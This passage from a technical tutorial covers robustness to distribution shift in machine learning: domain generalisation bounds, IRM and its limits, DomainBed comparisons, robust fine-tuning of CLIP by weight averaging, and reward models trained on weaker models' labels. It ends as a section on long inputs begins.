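The first term is the error on the training distribution. D measures how much inputs from P and Q differ, using pairs of classifiers of this type. Two classifiers may disagree more often on inputs from one distribution than on inputs from the other, and D is the largest difference in disagreement rate for any pair. J is the lowest sum of errors on P and Q that a single classifier of this type can achieve.

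To prove the limit, let h* be the classifier that achieves J. On Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most D higher on Q than on P, and on P they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these rates gives the limit.

If a detector has 5% error at the training hospitals, D is 8% and J is 3%, the detector's error at the new hospital can't exceed 16%. Developers can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, but J depends on labels from Q, which they don't have.

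### Making the features match

The limit suggests training a network so that the features its earlier layers compute have the same distribution in both domains, because D is then zero for any classifier that uses those features.

Domain-adversarial training (DANN) adds a second classifier that predicts an image's domain from its features. The earlier layers are trained to make this classifier fail while still producing features useful to the main classifier. CORAL instead penalises differences between domains in the means and covariances of their features. In domain adaptation, both methods match the features of training inputs to those of inputs from the target domain. In domain generalisation, they can only match the training domains to each other, with no guarantee that the new domain's features will match too.

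Matching can destroy useful information when the classes are more common in some domains than in others. Suppose 50% of the images from hospital A show a tumour but only 10% of those from hospital B do. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them must flag the same fraction of images at both. If it flags 30%, for example, it misclassifies at least 20% of the images at each hospital. Whatever fraction it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 40%, so matching has reduced D to zero but J is now at least 40%.

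One remedy is to match the features separately within each class, so that tumours at A look like tumours at B. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that this suits problems in which the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. When the input causes the label and hidden factors affect the input, they argue, matching within classes removes the information that predicts the label. Developers should then look for features that have the same relation to the label in every domain.

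Even matching features within each class can lose more useful information as the number of domains grows. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, proved that if the features must match exactly, adding a domain can never increase the information they carry about the label, and may reduce it. Exact matching discards a feature that is useful in four domains but looks different in a fifth.

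Another experiment tested CORAL on coloured and rotated digits, increasing the number of training domains while keeping the total number of examples fixed. With a weak matching penalty, accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the most domains. With a penalty 500 times as strong, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

### Invariant risk minimisation

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM, 2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues look for features on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain. The features don't have to look alike across domains. If surgical ink predicts cancer more strongly at one clinic than at another, the best classifier would weight ink differently at each clinic, so a model that meets IRM's condition can't rely on ink.

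Finding such features exactly is too hard, so in practice developers add a penalty to the loss:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here R_e(f) is the average loss in domain e, and w multiplies all the model's scores. If scaling the scores up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the derivative for that domain isn't zero and the penalty increases. λ sets the penalty's weight.

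Colored MNIST, the standard test of IRM, shows how this works. It consists of handwritten digits, and the label is 0 for digits 0 to 4 and 1 for digits 5 to 9. The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, then colour each digit red or green to agree with its label most of the time in training and rarely in the test. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives the rates, which imply these accuracies for a model that uses only one of the two features:

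| Domain | Accuracy from colour | Accuracy from the digit's shape |
|---|---|---|
| First training domain | 80% | 75% |
| Second training domain | 90% | 75% |
| Test domain | 10% | 75% |

ERM learns to use colour because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training. In the test domain, predictions based on colour are wrong 90% of the time.

Suppose the colour model is always 85% confident, which makes it overconfident in the first training domain and underconfident in the second. For a model whose score is always a or −a, the derivative is a × (confidence − accuracy). The colour model has a = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, so its derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to 0.015. A shape model that is always 75% confident has a derivative of zero in both domains.

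The colour model's losses add up to 0.85 and the shape model's to 1.12, so the shape model has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 19. At any finite λ, a model that uses a little colour still has a slightly lower total than one that ignores it, so λ has to be large.

### When IRM fails and when it works

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves for a simplified linear case that IRM can need more training domains than there are spurious features. With fewer domains, some combination of spurious features can have the same relation to the label in all of them, and IRM's penalty can't detect it. For example, hospitals may differ in scanner, stain, slide thickness and patient age, so data from three or four of them may not be enough. The paper also shows that when the features can be nonlinear, a model can nearly satisfy IRM's condition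 in training and still behave like ERM in a domain that differs enough from the training domains.

The IRM penalty is also weaker than the idea it is based on, because it only tests whether rescaling the classifier's scores would help, not whether a different classifier would. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), Kamath, Tangella and colleagues show that IRM can fail for this reason even with unlimited data.

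A variant of Colored MNIST illustrates their argument. Only 10% of its labels are flipped, the labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. A model that uses only shape has an error of 0.36 in every domain. A second model's output is 0.96 towards the shared answer when shape and colour agree, but only 0.29 towards the shape's answer when they disagree. Its IRM penalty is zero however strongly colour predicts the label, and its training errors are 0.30 and 0.24, so IRM selects it over the shape-only model. Its error in the test domain is 0.76, not much better than ERM's 0.85. This solution disappears when more than about 15% of the labels are flipped, so the original Colored MNIST, with 25%, doesn't reveal the problem.

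The best recent evidence in IRM's favour comes from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one experiment, they inserted a word that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but never agreed with it in the test data. On the book reviews, ERM scored 11.7% in the test and IRM scored 67.2%. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, IRM gained 7 to 58 points out-of-distribution and lost 2 to 12 points in-distribution.

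Invariant risk minimization (IRM) also helped with a correlation that the researchers hadn't added to the data themselves. They trained classifiers on a collection of biographies to distinguish pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and selected the examples so that gender predicted the profession in training but the relationship was reversed in the test. Average accuracy rose from 43% with empirical risk minimization (ERM) to 79% with IRM.

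The gains were smaller when the shortcut had its own meaning. On film reviews where actors' names were the shortcut, a penalty of λ = 10 raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. At λ = 100, the model relied much less on the names, but its accuracy fell to 70.4%.

Grunenwald and colleagues built their training domains so that the shortcut's strength differed between them. When they made the strength equal, IRM did no better than ERM, because it relies on that difference. They trained only a linear classifier on features from a frozen language model, so their results may not apply to training a whole network. They cite an earlier study in which IRM helped little when the domains were ordinary genres of text, and more when the researchers had built the domains around a known bias.

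### Equal losses and averaged parameters

Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses only the loss in each training domain. Its usual form, V-REx, adds a penalty proportional to the variance of these losses. On Colored MNIST, a model that uses colour has losses of 0.51 and 0.34 in the two training domains, while a model that uses shape has a loss of 0.56 in both, so a large enough penalty favours the shape model. Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training domains, whereas risk extrapolation is meant to cover somewhat larger changes of the same kind. But risk extrapolation assumes that every domain is about equally hard. If one hospital's images are blurry, the penalty can make the model worse at the other hospitals without improving it at the one with blurry images.

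In weight averaging, developers average a network's parameters over many training steps and use the result as the final model, without comparing domains. They hope that the averaged parameters lie in a flat region, where small changes barely affect the loss, and that such a model will also tolerate a change of domain. In *PatchGen* (2026), a form of weight averaging called SWAD raised a fine-tuned vision model's average accuracy over five datasets from 75.7% to 77.0%. Most of the gain came from two datasets, and accuracy on another fell slightly.

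### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of domain generalisation methods, often tested with different networks, data and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions. Its first version had nine methods, including ERM, IRM, DANN, CORAL and group DRO, and seven image datasets. For each method and held-out domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

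ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy over the seven datasets. CORAL did best, at 67.2%, and IRM scored 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules used for choosing settings.

Their ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets for which they made that comparison. On PACS it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ERM did better because of a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to training images, such as crops and colour shifts) and careful tuning. They point out that other methods might also improve with the same changes, so the result doesn't refute those methods. It does mean that many of the gains reported for earlier methods came from comparison with a weak baseline.

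The networks in that study are six years old, but a weak baseline can still make a new method appear to improve accuracy. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports results on PACS for ResNet-50 trained by ERM with different optimisers, the algorithms that update the parameters. Accuracy ranged from 79.9% to 88.2%, and almost any new objective would look good next to the lowest figure.

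### Choosing settings without the target

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate or IRM's λ. In ordinary training, developers choose them by accuracy on held-out data. When developers have no data from the target domain, their rule for choosing depends on an assumption about that domain, as the training objective does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

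They compared three rules for choosing settings. The first uses held-out examples from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn, as in the five-hospital example in section 2, and picks the settings with the best average on the domains left out. The third, which they call an oracle, uses labelled examples from the target. They included it to see what better selection might achieve, and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods.

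| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, average of seven datasets | ERM on Colored MNIST | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave out one training domain at a time | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the target (oracle) | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three choices of target, only one of which has reversed colours. On that target, IRM is no better than ERM when settings are chosen without target labels. A model that uses colour scores 85% on held-out training data and one that uses shape scores 75%, so choosing settings by this score favours models that use colour. IRM can solve the problem with the right settings, but they can't be identified without labels from the target.

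A paper could report an 18-point gain for IRM over ERM by choosing IRM's settings with the oracle and ERM's without it. The oracle also raises scores on real data. On TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife-camera photographs from four locations, ERM rises from 47.2% to 52.7% with the oracle. No method beat ERM by more than about two points on that dataset when both used held-out training examples.

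Chance also inflates results if researchers use the same test images to choose a setting and to report its accuracy. If 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the 20 will score about 83.7% on average.

The leave-one-out rule looks poor in the table mainly because of Colored MNIST, where only two training domains remain, so leaving one out means training on just one. It was also slightly worse on most of the other datasets. It is still a reasonable choice for a company with data from many hospitals.

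Behnam and Wang's 2026 paper is an example of selection on the target. It reports state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS, with 64.3% for its method and 62.2% for ERM. Behnam and Wang disclose that they chose the strength of their penalty by accuracy on the target, and ERM has no such penalty to choose. Both figures are more than 20 points below what ERM achieves with a fully trained ResNet-50 because they used a small network, ResNet-18, and froze it. When they trained the whole ResNet-18 and held out photographs, their method scored 95.0% and ERM scored 95.1%.

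### Results from 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks for MMDG-Bench to compare ERM with eight specialised methods on recognising actions, diagnosing faults in motors and judging sentiment. They used the same data splits for every method and chose settings on the training domains. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains over ERM.

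Some methods beat ERM by more than that summary suggests. On motor faults, MOOSA averaged 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. On actions in three kitchens, the best method using video and sound, MBCD, scored 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. On sentiment, the best method beat ERM by only one point.

Choosing a method in advance is harder. MBCD did best on those kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, at 69.1%. MOOSA is the most promising of the group because its average accuracy was higher than ERM's on every task when it was trained on several domains. It trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one kind of signal from another, so its success is not evidence that matching features across domains helps. On motor faults, even MOOSA was far below the 99.9% accuracy of a model trained on the target motors.

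*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that no alternative objective significantly beat ERM in either of its two settings. Several did significantly worse in one setting, and none differed significantly from ERM in the other.

Some published gains also shrink when other researchers repeat the work. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists both published and reproduced scores on TerraIncognita. The method IB-ERM leads ERM by 10.3 points in the published scores (56.4% to 46.1%) but by 1.3 points in the reproduced ones (50.3% to 49.0%).

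Success on Colored MNIST doesn't guarantee success on other images either. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026), in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, present a method called CRO, which trains the classifier against simulated versions of the target domain. With reversed colours, CRO scored 76%, about the most a classifier can score from shape alone, while all 14 earlier methods in their table scored around 10%. They chose settings without using the target domain. On PACS, CRO scored 84.6%, slightly below ERM's 85.5%.

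PACS scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers start from different pretrained networks, called backbones. *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses ResNet-50, while *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) and *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) include results for CLIP, which can classify images from written class names without any training on PACS.

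| Backbone | Method | Accuracy on PACS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ERM | 85.5% | Jalaldoust and Bareinboim |
| ResNet-50 | CORAL | 86.2% | Jalaldoust and Bareinboim |
| ResNet-50 | PP-CPCANet | 85.1% | *Projection Pursuit CPCANet for Domain Generalization* |
| DeiT-S | ERM | 86.2% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DeiT-S | MESSI | 90.9% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.9% | *PatchGen* |
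| DINOv2 ViT-B | Fine-tuning with SWAD | 96.5% | *PatchGen* |
| CLIP ViT-B | No training on PACS | 96.1% | *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* |
| CLIP ViT-L | No training on PACS | 98.4% | *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* |

Changing the backbone raises accuracy by more than ten points, while changing the method on a fixed backbone usually makes a difference of about one. MESSI, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, seems to be an exception. It matches features only between the domains that each part of the network handles. In their table, it beats ERM on ResNet-50 by 7.1 points and ERM on MESSI's own backbone by 4.7. ERM scores 89.1% when it also has MESSI's extra layers, so the new objective adds only 1.8 points. Matching features across all the domains in that network lowered accuracy to 87.1%.

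CLIP's training data contained many drawings and sketches, and this domain contamination means that the CLIP scores are not evidence of generalisation to unseen styles. On TerraIncognita, where web images are less relevant, the smaller CLIP model scores only 34.4% without further training, well below ERM on ResNet-50. A developer should therefore compare backbones on data like their own rather than choose one by its PACS score.

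### Choosing an approach

Methods that compare training domains need at least two of them. When Cho and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, adding CORAL, one such method, to two standard optimisers left every reported accuracy unchanged. Developers with only one domain can still use augmentation, weight averaging and a better backbone.

When the training data covers a handful of domains, the right baseline is empirical risk minimization (ERM) on the strongest suitable backbone. Developers should tune it as carefully as any alternative, choose all settings without using data from the target domain, and test by holding out each training domain in turn. A new objective is worth adopting if it beats this baseline by more than the variation between random seeds on most of the held-out domains. An objective that does better on one domain and worse on three others may still raise the average,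 but that gives little reason to expect an improvement on a new domain.

The number of domains matters less than whether they differ from each other in the way the target will differ from them. Data from ten hospitals with the same make of scanner provide no information about a different make, and IRM can't identify a feature as unreliable if it was equally reliable at all ten. IRM is most promising when the developers know of a shortcut, have domains in which its strength clearly differs, and expect it to weaken or reverse in use. IRM doesn't require anyone to mark which images contain the shortcut. If class frequencies differ between domains, the developers should avoid matching features across domains without regard to class.

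When developers can get more varied data, it usually helps more than changing the training objective. In the Camelyon17 experiment in section 2, one slide from the new hospital raised accuracy there by 12 points, far more than any objective in DomainBed gained over ERM on average. Artificial variety seems to help less. *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026) trained models on synthetic examples that blend the training domains, and the largest gain over ERM on DomainNet, a large set of images in six styles, was about one point.

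New objectives can also slow training. The most accurate version of MESSI took about 12 times as long to train as ERM on ResNet-50. The extra training time is easier to justify when nobody can collect data from the target domain, for example because a new scanner isn't on the market yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that a developer who only wants to classify cartoons label a few of them.

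## Fine-tuning a pretrained model without losing robustness

Developers who start from a strong pretrained model usually fine-tune it on their own examples. This improves accuracy on similar inputs but can remove much of the pretrained model's robustness. The best-studied case is CLIP, the OpenAI model whose tests on drawings were described earlier.

### How CLIP works and how robust it was

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step uses 32,768 pairs. A contrastive loss trains the networks to make each image's numbers more similar to those of its own text and less similar to those of the other 32,767 texts.

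To use CLIP without task-specific training (zero-shot), a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon". CLIP picks the class whose text is most similar to the image. The vectors CLIP computes from these texts serve as the weights of the classifier's output layer.

The best zero-shot CLIP model was 76.2% accurate on ImageNet, about the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet itself. Radford and colleagues also tested zero-shot CLIP models and ImageNet-trained models on seven sets of images from other sources, including ImageNetV2, sketches and ObjectNet. The ImageNet-trained models did much worse on these than on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap by up to 75%. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP no more robust than ordinary ImageNet models on the artificially damaged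 images in ImageNet-C.

Radford and colleagues trained a new output layer on ImageNet's labelled images and left the rest of CLIP unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven other test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, which closely copies ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on artistic renditions and 3.8 points on ObjectNet.

### The training data made CLIP robust

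CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the captions, the contrastive loss, the written prompts, or the amount or variety of data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these explanations separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To test whether captions explain CLIP's robustness, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the text-trained model from OpenAI's trained text network raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

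They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping varied images but removing nearly all the language. They pretrained a network on 15 million Flickr images without captions, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

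Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone and changes to the prompts each gave little or no effective robustness. The amount of data couldn't explain the result either, since more data of the same kind only moves a model along the trend line. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. Captions helped indirectly by letting OpenAI use varied web images without paying anyone to label them.

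These models were much less accurate than OpenAI's, a limitation that *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also notes, so the experiments don't show whether language matters more at high accuracy. A later result is consistent with them, though. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained new networks to reproduce the features of pretrained models such as CLIP. The new networks did about as well as the originals in-distribution but closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness on the ImageNet-based tests. Reproducing good features on one set of images evidently doesn't ensure good features on others.

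### How fine-tuning distorts the features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains one way fine-tuning reduces robustness. It analyses a simple model, f(x) = v · Bx, in which B turns the input into features and v is the output layer. B comes from pretraining, but a new task usually needs a new output layer, which developers initialise with random numbers or zeros.

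The first predictions are therefore poor, and training corrects them by changing the output layer v and B together. The change to B is proportional to the error, to v and to the training input, so it alters the features only in directions that occur in the fine-tuning data. The output layer adapts to these altered features, so it is wrong for inputs whose features stayed the same.

Suppose each input has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already found the feature x₁ + x₂, so v = 1 would be perfect. But x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example. With very small training steps, the results are:

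| What the developers train | Final v | Final feature | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 1 | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
| Everything, starting from v = 0 | 0.79 | 1.27x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| Everything, starting from v = 2 | 1.82 | 0.55x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |

All three models fit the fine-tuning data perfectly, but only the first is right when x₂ isn't zero. Stopping early wouldn't help, because v moves from 0 up to 0.79, or from 2 down to 1.82, and never reaches 1. Kumar and colleagues proved more generally that, in linear networks with a layer initialized randomly or at zero, the out-of-distribution error stays above a fixed level throughout fine-tuning if the pretrained features are good enough.

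Real networks aren't linear, so the prediction was also tested on a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on animal photographs. The features of in-distribution images moved by 0.0188 on average and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is too small to say that a deep network's out-of-distribution features are "left behind".

### Training the output layer first

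Their remedy is to train the output layer alone until it works well with the pretrained features, and then fine-tune the whole network. The errors are small when the second stage begins, so the features change much less. In the animal experiment, the features moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the example above, the second stage would change nothing, because v would already be 1.

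Kumar and colleagues compared the methods on ten shifts, including sketches to paintings and North American satellite images to African and European ones:

| Method | Average in-distribution accuracy | Average out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train the output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

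The two-stage method takes about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, even when its learning rate and stopping point were chosen using the out-of-distribution test data.

Training only the output layer was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the two smallest shifts, ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1. On CIFAR-10.1, which closely resembles the CIFAR-10 test set, it scored 82.7%, compared with 92.3% for fine-tuning. A developer who expects inputs much like the fine-tuning data therefore has less reason to preserve the pretrained features, though the two-stage method did best on both of these shifts too. Training only the output layer can also do worse than fine-tuning when the pretrained features are poor.

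### Averaging the old and new weights

Starting with a good output layer doesn't always preserve robustness. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet starting from its zero-shot output layer, which already worked well. Average accuracy on five shifted test sets still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

Their remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the two models. If θ₀ is the list of all the weights before fine-tuning and θ₁ is the list afterwards, the new model has weights

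θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α = 0 gives the original model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 afterwards, α = 0.5 gives 0.4. The result is a single network that costs no more to run than either original.

| CLIP model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Averaged, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

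The averaged model beats both originals on both measures. Randomly assigning half of the images to each original would give a score of only 71.0% on the shifted sets.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when developers know nothing more about the shift. Choosing the best value with the test data raised the shifted average by only half a point, to 77.4%. Developers can try other values without any new training.

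Averaging also makes fine-tuning less sensitive to its settings. Models fine-tuned at two different learning rates scored within 0.3 points of each other on ImageNet, but their accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points, so no one could have picked the better rate using an ordinary validation set. Averaging recovered most of the accuracy lost at the higher rate.

Later methods try to prevent this loss of robustness during training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning with CLIP's contrastive loss beat using the usual classification loss. In *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), Chopra, Halbe and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP so that its ImageNet accuracy rose by 10.8 points while its out-of-distribution accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.0%. They also trained it to resist images altered on purpose to cause mistakes, and such training often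 lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### When averaging works

If developers fine-tune only the output layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores. This helps when each model is more confident on the inputs it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on the shifted datasets and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the more reliable model tended to determine the combined prediction.

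Averaging every layer is riskier because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. If two networks were trained from different random starting points, the same unit may detect ears in one and wheels in the other, and the averaged unit detects neither. Such averaged networks typically do no better than guessing. A fine-tuned model starts from the pretrained weights, so its units usually still detect the same things, and accuracy stays high for any weighted average of the two models.

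Fine-tuning that moves the weights too far can break this connection. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that α = 0.5 was no longer close to the best choice with its own training method, possibly for this reason.

The original model must also be able to make predictions for the task. CLIP has a zero-shot output layer, but many pretrained models don't. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) handled these by training an output layer first, then averaging that model with the fully fine-tuned one.

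### When more pretraining data made the result worse

In *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found cases in which the worst model to fine-tune was the one pretrained on the most varied data, even though such data might be expected to make a model more robust. They fine-tuned a model on one of eight shifted versions of ImageNet, such as sketches, cartoons and ObjectNet, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each of the eight.

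Their results give these average accuracies on the datasets that a model was not fine-tuned on. All the models have the same architecture, and all had already trained on ImageNet before the experiment:

| Method | Pretrained on ImageNet (1.3 million images) | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K (14 million) | Pretrained on LAION-2B (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 41.8% | 56.6% | 60.4% |
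| Fine-tune everything | 43.1% | 51.1% | 22.3% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 44.1% | 54.0% | 23.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 45.4% | 58.3% | 38.8% |
| LoRA | 42.7% | 54.5% | 56.8% |
| Output layer only | 42.5% | 56.3% | 58.4% |

Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The model pretrained on LAION-2B performed best before fine-tuning and by far the worst after ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI's CLIP, pretrained on 400 million images, lost just as much. A randomly initialized output layer can't explain the loss, because these models already had a suitable output layer from their ImageNet training.

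Hwang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the collapse. The LAION-2B model learned the new data more slowly than the ImageNet-21K model, so it wasn't overfitting sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation photographs caused a similar collapse, so sketches and cartoons weren't the cause.

The size of the fine-tuning set was a major factor. Fine-tuning a LAION-2B model on a small sample of ImageNet lowered its accuracy even on ImageNet. An ordinary held-out test would have revealed this drop. The main comparison used one learning rate for all the models, which may have been too high for some. In the small-sample experiment, however, the loss persisted across different learning rates and training lengths. The researchers don't know why the models with the most pretraining data are so fragile.

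The LAION-2B model still scored 58.4% with only its output layer retrained, well above the ImageNet model's best score, so a smaller pretraining set isn't preferable. A developer with a large pretrained model and little data should start by retraining only the output layer or using LoRA.

### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

A similar problem affects language models that judge answers. A reward model gives an answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and developers use these scores to train chat models. They train the reward model on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other. The predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

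1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

so a two-point lead in score means an 88% chance of being preferred.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied reward models that learn from a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model learned from a dataset's preference labels, then labelled new pairs for a larger model to learn from. The researchers tested the larger model on the same dataset and on other datasets about the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

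Models that improved on the dataset they were trained on didn't always improve on others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data with a method that rewards confident predictions. It beat its small teacher by 3.3 points on that data but was 0.3 points worse than the teacher on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset.

Their remedy, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and adds a penalty to the loss:

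loss = preference loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the two models' features)

The penalty covers the last layer's features for the tokens of both answers, and λ was 0.0001. Training can still change these features, but only if this improves the model's predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Training took about 14% longer in one typical run, and the frozen copy isn't needed after training.

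These are accuracies for Llama reward models trained on HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, where guessing would score 50%:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large model, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Weights averaged with the original, α = 0.75 | 75.4% | 57.1% | 69.2% |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 76.7% | 57.1% | 72.9% |
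| ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

Averaging helped less than it had for CLIP, and values of α below 0.75 did substantial harm. This may be because the original language model had never been trained to score answers, so moving towards it also meant losing some ability to do the task.

The gains from ANCHOR in this table are larger than usual. Across all the out-of-distribution tests, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of only 0.9 points. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored lower on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR (56.8%) than without it (59.4%).

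Most of the remaining error has a different source. Even large models trained on one dataset's labels scored an average of 5.2 points lower on other datasets than models trained on those datasets. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens and Anthropic Helpful's average 56, and different kinds of judges labeled the datasets. These judges may disagree about the same pair of answers, so some of the shortfall is probably concept shift, which preserving the original features can't fix.

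The small teacher can also face inputs unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a teacher trained on clean ImageNet photographs to label corrupted ones, then trained a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model ended up less accurate than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of corruption.

### A procedure for fine-tuning

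Developers need two sets of labelled shifted examples, one for making choices and one for the final test. They can then proceed as follows:

1. Measure the pretrained model on in-distribution and shifted examples before changing it. If it can't attempt the task yet, train only an output layer and measure that model instead.
2. Fine-tune lightly, with a low learning rate and few passes through the data. Train the output layer first unless the model already has a good one. With little data, train only the output layer or use LoRA.
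3. Compare the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same shifted examples.
4. Average their weights with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and measure each result.
5. If the shifted score has fallen and averaging doesn't restore it, stop and go back to the model from step 1.

Suppose a pretrained model scores 70% in-distribution and 66% on the shifted examples, and fine-tuning changes these scores to 88% and 60%. If averaging the two models with α = 0.5 gives 87% and 69%, the developers should use the averaged model. If the best average reaches only 62% on the shifted examples, more fine-tuning on the same data is unlikely to help, and they should label examples from the new distribution instead.

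## Handling inputs longer than those seen in training

Language models often receive inputs far longer than a typical training text, such as a long contract or a whole code repository. They can fail when the input is longer than anything in training. A different problem is that they can do worse on a long input than on a short version of the same task, even when the long input fits easily inside the advertised context window.

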